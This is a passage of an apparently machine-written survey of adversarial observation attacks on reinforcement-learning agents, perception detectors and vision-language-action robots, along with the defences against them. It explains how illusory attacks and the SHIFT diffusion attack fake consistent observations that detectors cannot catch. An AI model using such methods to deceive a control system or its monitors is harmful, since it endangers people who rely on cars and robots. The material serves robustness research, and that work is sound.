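Every coupled sequence of errors also satisfies the ordinary limit, so coupling can never make a perfect adversary stronger. Whether it makes one weaker depends on the task. For the robot that moves half the remaining distance, the steady 20 cm bias is already the worst error in the ball, because no sequence of errors can keep the robot more than 20 cm from the mark. Coupling still allows this bias, so it doesn't weaken the adversary. If the robot overcorrects and moves one and a half times the measured distance, the worst attack is an alternating error, which coupling would rule out. This error makes the robot swing 60 cm either side of the mark, three times the effect of the bias.

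In practice, attackers search imperfectly, and a smaller set is easier to search. When Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR policy, a tight limit of 0.02 on the change between steps worked well, and the policy's return rose as they loosened the limit. A looser limit still allows every attack that the tight one did, so the searches under looser limits must have missed more damaging attacks.

A defence that does well against independent errors but fails against coupled ones was never robust inside the ordinary ball, because the ball contains the coupled errors too. Researchers who test against the ordinary ball should therefore also include coupled searches. Liang and colleagues had to tune the limit on how much the error can change between steps, because they found that a limit close to zero makes the attack weak again.

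### What past readings reveal

A policy with memory gives the adversary another reason to avoid sudden jumps. Suppose the robot approaching the mark knows that no reading is wrong by more than 20 cm and that it moves exactly as commanded. Under the alternating error, its first reading is 20 cm, so it is somewhere between 0 and 40 cm. It moves 10 cm, so it is now between 10 and 50 cm. Its next reading is −10 cm, which allows only positions from −30 to 10 cm. Only its true position, 10 cm, fits both readings.

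Under the constant bias, the sensor reads 20 cm and then 30 cm. Both readings are compatible with any position from 10 to 50 cm after the move, and later readings never narrow this range. The readings are the same as those of a robot with a perfect sensor that started 20 cm further along. Only outside information, such as a known starting point, can reveal the bias.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) builds this kind of reasoning into a DQN. The agent keeps a set of possible true states and takes the action with the highest worst-case value over that set. Computing the set exactly is infeasible in large tasks, so a recurrent network approximates it by generating possible states from past observations and actions.

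*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a follow-up paper, tested where the protection comes from by combining different ways of learning action values with different rules for choosing actions. The experiments used CartPole and discrete and continuous versions of a grid world. Most of the robustness came from applying the worst-case rule when the agent acts. Agents that trained with the rule but acted on the latest reading alone did about as well under attack as ordinary Q-learning.

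The tracking and the search therefore have to run on the robot at every decision. On the discrete grid, the rule was also too cautious with no attacker, because the set rarely shrank to a single state. For the continuous tasks, the program used the true dynamics to compute a set guaranteed to contain the true state. A learned set of guesses failed on CartPole.

The LSTM policies that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021 instead learn what to remember, from training sequences of up to 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds of hopping. Memory alone made little difference to robustness, but adding it to ATLA helped on all four robots. A network probably needs false readings in its training to learn how to correct them from past observations.

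### Rebuilding the true state

Other defences try to repair the observation before it reaches the policy, using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps until the result resembles its training data. Sun and Zheng's method, DP-DQN, does this for Atari games. A frame with a small change to every pixel is usually one the game could never display, and the model moves it back towards a valid frame. The method does not require a value for ε. Sun and Zheng report much better results than earlier defences under strong attacks and similar results under weak ones.

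DMBP, a related method for simulated robots, rebuilds the current state using earlier estimates. It learns from recordings of unperturbed runs. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it withstood Gaussian and uniform noise, the MAD attack and an attack that minimises the action value. However, users have to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each kind and size of noise.

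That paper studies observations with an unknown offset. DMBP alone did poorly on them because it relies on the true initial state, so the researchers forecast the offset and subtracted it before applying DMBP. The difficulty is the same as for the robot with the constant bias, whose readings are all consistent with one another.

### Attacks that look like ordinary runs

An adversary can exploit this consistency deliberately. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, require the whole sequence of observations and actions to look statistically normal. Let ρ be the probability distribution of these sequences without an attack and ρ_ν the distribution under the adversary ν. The adversary minimises the policy's return subject to

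$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\kappa$$

where the threshold κ limits how easily a statistical test could tell the two apart. If κ is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test on the sequences can do better than guessing.

Their simplest example has one decision and two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. An ordinary adversary always reports the wrong state, which reduces the average return from 1 to 0. But the agent now observes A two thirds of the time, and it could notice this change over many episodes. A perfect illusory adversary always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent then observes A and B with their usual frequencies, although two thirds of the reports are false. The average return is 1/6, so the adversary does slightly less damage when it stays hidden.

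For longer tasks, the perfect attack first reports a mirror image of the true starting state. It then simulates how that false state would respond to the agent's actions and reports the result, which gives the agent a physically correct but false run. These observations can be very far from the true states, so no small norm ball contains them.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks with a small nonzero threshold and a per-step ℓ2 limit of 0.2, after scaling each observation by its largest absolute value. They compared these attacks with the learned adversary SA-RL under the same limit. The detector learned from normal runs, and they set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them. Each entry gives the return and the share of episodes in which the detector reported an attack.

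| Task | Return without attack | SA-RL | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

Having to look normal hardly weakened the attack on CartPole, but the perfect attack did limited damage to the hopper. Ten people who watched videos of Pendulum and CartPole called 81% of the SA-RL runs suspicious, compared with 32% of the runs under the trained illusory attack and 34% of the normal runs. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference between the illusory and normal runs.

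Defences designed for small perturbations also helped less at this size. On average across the attacks tested, adding noise to the observations, as Kumar and colleagues do, improved performance under attack by 61% at a limit of 0.05 but by only 15% at 0.2. ATLA improved it by 10% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.2.

To carry out an illusory attack, the attacker must know how the environment behaves and control the observations throughout the run. The experiments also assume that the agent cannot see its rewards while it acts, since unexpectedly low rewards could reveal the attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that illusory attacks do not scale to camera images, and instead uses a diffusion model to generate false images that fit the history.

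Many attacks inside an ordinary ball make consecutive readings contradict each other, and anomaly detectors can catch these. No detector can catch a perfect illusory attack from the observations alone. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the hardware and the channels that carry the readings. A second sensor outside the attacker's control would also help, and it could reveal a constant bias that no attacker caused.

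## Camera images and perception errors

A camera gives a policy thousands of pixel values. A norm measures how much those values change, but not whether the change should affect the policy's action. Researchers raised this objection earlier for image classifiers, and it is just as serious for robots, because the object that matters most may cover only a few pixels.

Suppose a car's camera produces an 84 × 84 greyscale image with light sky (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) above a dark road (0.1). A distant pedestrian covers ten pixels, each 0.3 lighter than the road. The table gives the size of three possible changes to this image. The size given for the tilt includes only the movement of the horizon.

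| Change | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight brightens every pixel by 0.05 | 353 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| A loose bracket tilts the camera by one degree | 25 | 3.1 | 0.58 |
| The pedestrian disappears from the image | 3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

The sunlight and the tilt don't change the right driving decision, but removing the pedestrian from the image could lead to a fatal accident. In all three norms, a ball large enough to contain the tilted image also contains the image without the pedestrian. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 contains the brighter image and excludes the one without the pedestrian, but it would contain both if the pedestrian wore dark clothes and were only 0.05 lighter than the road.

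### Simple image changes in Atari games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested how Atari agents cope with such changes. The ordinary agents learned with double DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates action values more accurately. In each test, Korkmaz made the same simple change to every frame, without using any knowledge of the policy. For comparison, Korkmaz also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to each frame that alters the agent's action.

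Korkmaz used LPIPS, a perceptual distance meant to match human judgement, to measure how different the frames look. LPIPS runs two images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations at several layers, so identical images have a distance of 0. The table gives the share of the score that ordinary agents lost, then the perceptual distance. A loss of 100% means the agent got the lowest possible score.

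| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 98.2% / 0.066 | 99.5% / 0.613 |
| Brightness and contrast | 96.6% / 0.031 | 100% / 0.219 |
| Blur | 97.9% / 0.167 | 100% / 0.035 |
| Rotation by 1.4° (BankHeist) or 3° (Pong) | 99.7% / 0.052 | 99.0% / 0.102 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 98.5% / 0.049 | 100% / 0.246 |
| Compression artefacts | 98.0% / 0.024 | 96.2% / 0.251 |
| Slight change of perspective | 99.8% / 0.040 | 99.6% / 0.014 |

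The simple changes did about as much damage as the attack, usually at a smaller perceptual distance. But not every attack is easier to see than a rotation, since PA-AD defeated a Pong agent with changes that nobody could see. Some of the simple changes were also obvious. Korkmaz chose the settings separately for each game, and the contrast setting for Riverraid would turn every pixel below grey level 115 black.

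Korkmaz then applied the same changes to agents trained with the state-adversarial penalty (SA-DDQN) and with RADIAL. At the settings in the table, the performance of nearly every agent collapsed, whatever its training. But when Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes, adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels of brightness to every pixel wiped out nearly all of the adversarially trained agents' performance and barely affected the ordinary agents.

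Those agents had trained against changes of about one grey level, so their training never covered such a brightening. Surprisingly, they did worse than agents with no robust training. But the collapse probably does not affect every defended policy. Oikarinen and colleagues had reported a perfect Pong score for RADIAL under attacks of up to five grey levels, which could have included a uniform brightening of that size.

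However, in one experiment where Korkmaz blurred the frames of BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost only 0.3% of its score, while the ordinary agent lost 98.3%.

Korkmaz explains the overall pattern with spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual variation across an image, such as overall lighting, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The Carlini–Wagner attack increased an image's high-frequency energy, compression reduced it, and changes of brightness and perspective reduced the low-frequency energy. On this account, training against small pixel changes protects an agent from fine speckle but makes it more sensitive to changes at other frequencies.

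That fits the SA-DDQN agent's resistance to blur, since blurring removes fine detail that the agent may have learned to ignore. It does not explain why the RADIAL agent lost 98.5% under the same blur, or why the SA-DDQN agent lost 96% under compression, which also removes fine detail. The analysis shows which frequencies each change affects, but not which ones the agents rely on.

### False images that look real

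Rotating or brightening a frame leaves every object in the scene. Sun and colleagues, whose 2025 paper shares two authors with the DP-DQN defence, argue that this is a weakness of earlier attacks. Ball-limited attacks rarely change what an image shows, even at a radius of 15/255, so a defence that cleans up images can undo them. Their own attack, SHIFT, produces false images that show a different scene. They define the properties of such an image in terms of valid images, which are those the environment can produce under some policy:

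- A false image is realistic if it lies within a small ℓ2 distance of some valid image.
- It changes the meaning of the scene if the nearest valid image is not the true one.
- It is history-aligned if the nearest valid image could follow the agent's last few observations.
- A run of false images is trajectory-faithful if their total ℓ2 distance from the true images is small.

The definition of realism still uses a norm ball, but the ball can be centred on any valid image instead of only the true one. If an attack adds faint speckle to a frame, the nearest valid image is still the true frame, so the meaning stays the same. The definition of a change in meaning is broad enough to cover a bird in a slightly different part of the sky as well as a missing pedestrian.

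A driving simulator has too many valid images to list, so Sun and colleagues approximate these tests. To test realism, they use an autoencoder trained on ordinary frames and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that a frame is unusual.

SHIFT generates its images with a diffusion model trained on ordinary runs and steers them towards scenes in which the policy would choose a harmful action. One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and might erase a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate image of a street. The other, SHIFT-I, builds on the false history it has already generated, so a car approaching a crossing might appear to have already passed it. The attacker is very powerful because it has access to the policy, any defences and the true states in real time.

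The table gives average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN earned 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Policy | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA penalty | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
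| WocaR | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Policies trained against norm-ball perturbations had almost no protection in Pong or AirSim. The diffusion-based defences, DP-DQN and DMBP, did better against SHIFT-O in AirSim but not against SHIFT-I, whose images are consistent with one another. The damage was less severe in Freeway, where the four defended policies in the table kept more than half of the ordinary agent's normal reward under SHIFT-O. In Doom, when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, all but one of the policies stayed within 30% of the ordinary agent's normal score.

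Sun and colleagues also compared SHIFT with older attacks on the DP-DQN policy in Freeway. The agent earned a reward of 29.0 under projected gradient descent with a radius of 15/255, 27.2 under a one-degree rotation, and 21.8 under SHIFT-O. SHIFT-O reduced the reward more than the rotation did even though it changed the agent's action on fewer steps (23% compared with 27%). Its perceptual distance was also far smaller, at 0.0008 compared with 0.035 for the rotation and 0.167 for the gradient attack.

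They conclude that existing attacks can achieve only two of three properties: changing the meaning of the image, agreeing with the history and staying faithful to the true run. Attacks limited to a small norm ball are consistent with the history and faithful to the true run, but they rarely change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true images, but it can contradict the previous frame, for example by making a pedestrian suddenly vanish. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and stays consistent with earlier frames, but it drifts away from the real scene.

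They call this a "fundamental trilemma", but they support it by comparing existing methods, not with a proof, and they leave finding a better attack as an open problem. All three properties can hold together at particular moments. For example, if a distant pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van, an image that omits the pedestrian for one more frame is close to the truth, fits the earlier frames and hides the most important object.

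### When a detector feeds the policy

Detectors can also miss objects when there is no attacker. In many cars and robots, a detector turns camera images into a list of objects, with a position, size, velocity and type for each, and the policy receives only this list. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) distinguishes missed objects, nonexistent "ghost" objects, wrong positions and wrong velocities. A large position error can count as both a missed object and a ghost. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) explains that a ghost can make a car brake for no reason, while a missed object can keep it from braking when it should.

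These errors are discrete because the detector either reports an object or omits it. It gives each candidate a confidence score, and the program discards candidates that score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.21 to 0.19 disappears from the list, so a tiny change in the image can cause a large change in the observation.

A norm cannot compare lists of detected objects that have different lengths. A program can avoid this by using a fixed number of slots, each with a flag that is 1 if the slot holds an object and 0 if it is empty. Missing one pedestrian then changes one flag by 1. But an ℓ∞ ball that contains this error also contains lists in which every flag is wrong, with all the real objects missing and a false object in every empty slot. An ℓ1 ball of radius 1 allows only one wrong flag, but under the ℓ1 norm a missing pedestrian is no larger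 an error than a one-metre position error.

Detailed counts of such errors come mostly from older pedestrian detectors. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 402 false detections and 148 missed pedestrians by cause, using a detector set to give one false detection per ten images. Most of the false detections were of background, mainly vertical structures, and many others were second detections of the same person. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) found that up to 18% of the paths in its data had no detection at any point. Trackers, which link detections from one frame to the next, removed many false detections but recovered few missed people. Current detectors are better, so these rates are out of date, but the same kinds of error still occur.

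How often a perception system misses an object depends on the scene. *PEM* (2023), a work on simulating perception errors, lists several factors: the object's position, size, colour and material, and whether something blocks the view. A large car nearby is easier to detect than a child half hidden behind it, so no single radius or miss rate describes both.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) measured how much these dependencies matter. They trained models to imitate the errors of three modern camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives. The simplest model drew errors from a fixed Gaussian distribution for each type of object and dropped objects at random. A better model predicted each error from the object's own properties. EMPERROR, a neural network, also takes the other objects and the road map into account, which lets it reproduce duplicate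 detections and errors shared by a row of parked cars.

Each model's score was the gap between its error curve and the real detector's. For position errors of the DETR3D detector, the gap was 0.479 for the fixed Gaussian, 0.120 for a model that treated each object separately, and 0.053 for EMPERROR. Most of the improvement thus came from letting the error depend on the object, and letting it also depend on the rest of the scene reduced the gap further.

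Misses also tend to last for several frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the causes, such as an obstruction, usually persist. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

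Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of 14 consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%, even though the overall miss rate is still 10%. The length of each run of misses also mattered in the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), where a car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead could still avoid a collision if each run was short enough.

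A useful perturbation set for such a car would therefore limit how many objects can be missing and for how long, and let those limits vary with distance and visibility.

### Robots and cars with imperfect cameras

Many newer policies use camera images directly. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) map images and a written instruction to robot movements. Most learn by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but a wrong image can still cause wrong movements, as it can in a policy trained on reward.

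*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLAs on simulated household tasks. The table gives the success rates of five of them, in percent. The wrist camera is mounted on the robot's arm, and the main camera films the scene from outside.

| Model | Original | Main camera moved | Lighting changed | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
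| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 |

Moving the camera usually hurt performance the most, although the objects and the task stayed the same. Some moves doubled the camera's distance from the scene. The wrist camera helped a great deal because it still had a normal view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

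Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, tested models on up to 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion that were not in their training data. On one set of simulated tasks, the strongest distortions lowered the success rate of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, from 96.0% to 58.5%. Fu and colleagues replaced the part that connects VLA-Adapter's vision network to its language model with one designed to filter out noise. The success rate of the new model, StableVLA, fell only from 96.2% to 82.0%.

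They also smeared oil on a real robot's camera lens or put a plastic cover over it. Averaged over four tasks, the cover lowered StableVLA's success rate from 60% to 47.5% and that of π₀.₅, a larger model, from 82.5% to 52.5%. StableVLA's rate fell less, but π₀.₅ still succeeded slightly more often with the cover on. With ten trials per task and condition, that difference could easily be chance.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), severe image noise also lowered the overall score of the driving planner DiffusionDrive from 88.0 to 78.1 out of 100. Across six models, adjusting the system while it drove recovered 58% of the accuracy lost in fog, but only 26% in snow and 25% under changed brightness.

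### Sets with a few parameters

Instead of allowing every pixel to change separately, researchers can describe a physical change with a few numbers. If T(s; φ) is the image after a change with parameters φ, and Φ is the set of allowed parameters, the perturbation set is

$$B(s)=\{\,T(s;\varphi):\varphi\in\Phi\,\}$$

For a tilted camera, φ is a single angle. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives similar formulas for glare, fog, motion blur and dirt on the lens. Its fog formula mixes the image I with a cloudy pattern M:

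$$I'=(1-\alpha)\,I+255\,\alpha M$$

The opacity α ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. With α = 0.5 and M = 0.8, a dark pixel goes from grey level 40 to 122, and a light pixel goes from 200 to 202. The fog halves the contrast between them, from 160 grey levels to 80.

An ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of at least 82 grey levels to contain this foggy image. The adversary could then reduce the difference between two pixels by up to 164 grey levels, which is enough to erase most objects. The fog formula allows the haze but does not let the adversary erase a particular pedestrian in clear air.

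A set with one parameter is also easy to search. Checking rotations of up to 3° in either direction in steps of 0.1° takes only 61 images. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters, and six parameters with ten values each give a million.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, 2026) used a six-parameter set to describe a coloured spotlight: its hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. On one set of simulated tasks, random spotlights lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, another small VLA, from 81.2% to 15.4%. The worst spotlight found by a search lowered it to zero.

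Training on images with randomly altered colours gave a success rate of 78.8% under the worst spotlight. But the model learned to ignore colour, because the training allowed any change of hue and could turn a red ball blue. On real tasks that required choosing between a red and a blue ball, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model. When Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed in training and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, the success rate was 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under attack.

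A perturbation set with few parameters can contain image changes that alter the correct action, just as a norm ball can. The designer has to know which image features matter for the task.

Other researchers obtain the perturbation set by moving a real or simulated camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) penalises a vision-language-action policy when two views of the same scene lead to different movements. This penalty resembles the state-adversarial one, but uses a set of camera views instead of a norm ball. The training also improved performance from camera positions that were not used in training.

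### Sets learned from examples

Some changes, such as the way a room looks under different lamps, are hard to express in a formula but easy to photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a neural network on pairs of images, one ordinary and one altered. The network g takes an image x and a list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. The learned set is

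$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The norm ball still applies, but to the code z instead of the pixels. If g only added z to the image, the set would be the ordinary ball. When g is a trained network, it can turn a small change in z into a change of lighting across the whole picture.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set. The set should contain a close match for every real altered image, and real altered images should have a high probability when codes are drawn at random. The first test alone is not enough, because a large enough ordinary ball would pass it while also containing countless images that no camera would produce.

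One perturbation set was trained on 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion of CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives classification accuracy in percent. The last column shows accuracy against a gradient attack that could choose any code within a radius of 10.2.

| Training | Unaltered images | Distorted images | Three new distortions | Attack in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
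| Against an ℓ∞ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 23.6 |
| Against an ℓ2 ball | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 20.6 |
| On distorted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Against the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training against the learned set gave the best results on all altered images, with almost no loss on unaltered ones. Its lead in the last column is unsurprising, since training and testing used the same set. The table also has some evidence for the ball. Both kinds of ball training improved accuracy on the distorted images, unlike the training of the Atari agents whose performance collapsed under brighter light.

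In a second experiment, the set covered 25 lighting conditions, and the task was to label the materials in a photograph. Under the strongest attack, training against the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on photographs under different lights. But direct training was more accurate when an attacker did not choose the lighting, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, similarly limit changes to the latent code of an image generator, choosing directions that alter features such as lighting or the angle of a face.

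Learned sets also suit detectors, because researchers can collect pairs by running a detector on recordings with known object positions. Hanselmann and colleagues built such a set with EMPERROR by letting an adversary move each latent number up to κ standard deviations from its mean, which again gave a box in latent space. They searched this box for detection errors that would make a driving planner plan a collision within three seconds.

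For the BEVFormer detector, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.4% with typical errors from the model to 4.5% for κ = 1 and 6.2% for κ = 3. The harmful errors were no larger overall than the real detector's, so this adversary is much more realistic than one that can move every object at will. The planner had learned by imitation, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting to it.

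### Why the ball is easier to use

The alternatives describe camera errors better, but they are harder to search. To evaluate each spotlight, Watanabe and colleagues had to run the robot through its tasks, which took so long that they tested only half of the ten tasks at a time. For training, they replaced the search for the worst colours with random sampling, which can miss most of the damage that a thorough search finds.

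Wong and Kolter certified classifiers by adding noise to the latent code. The certificate covers every image the generator can produce from codes within the certified radius, but not a real foggy photograph that the generator fails to reproduce. They acknowledge that a learned set "lacks the mathematical rigor of previous sets".

Researchers also have to agree on which set to use. For a ball, they need only name a norm and a radius, but collections of natural changes differ in what they include. Fu and colleagues used up to 19 camera distortions, while *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses 41, each at five levels of severity. A learned set depends on the training images and the generator, so two teams that photograph the same fog can end up with different sets. Wong and Kolter published their trained generators, so others can test against the same images,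 but a robot with a different camera would still need its own examples.
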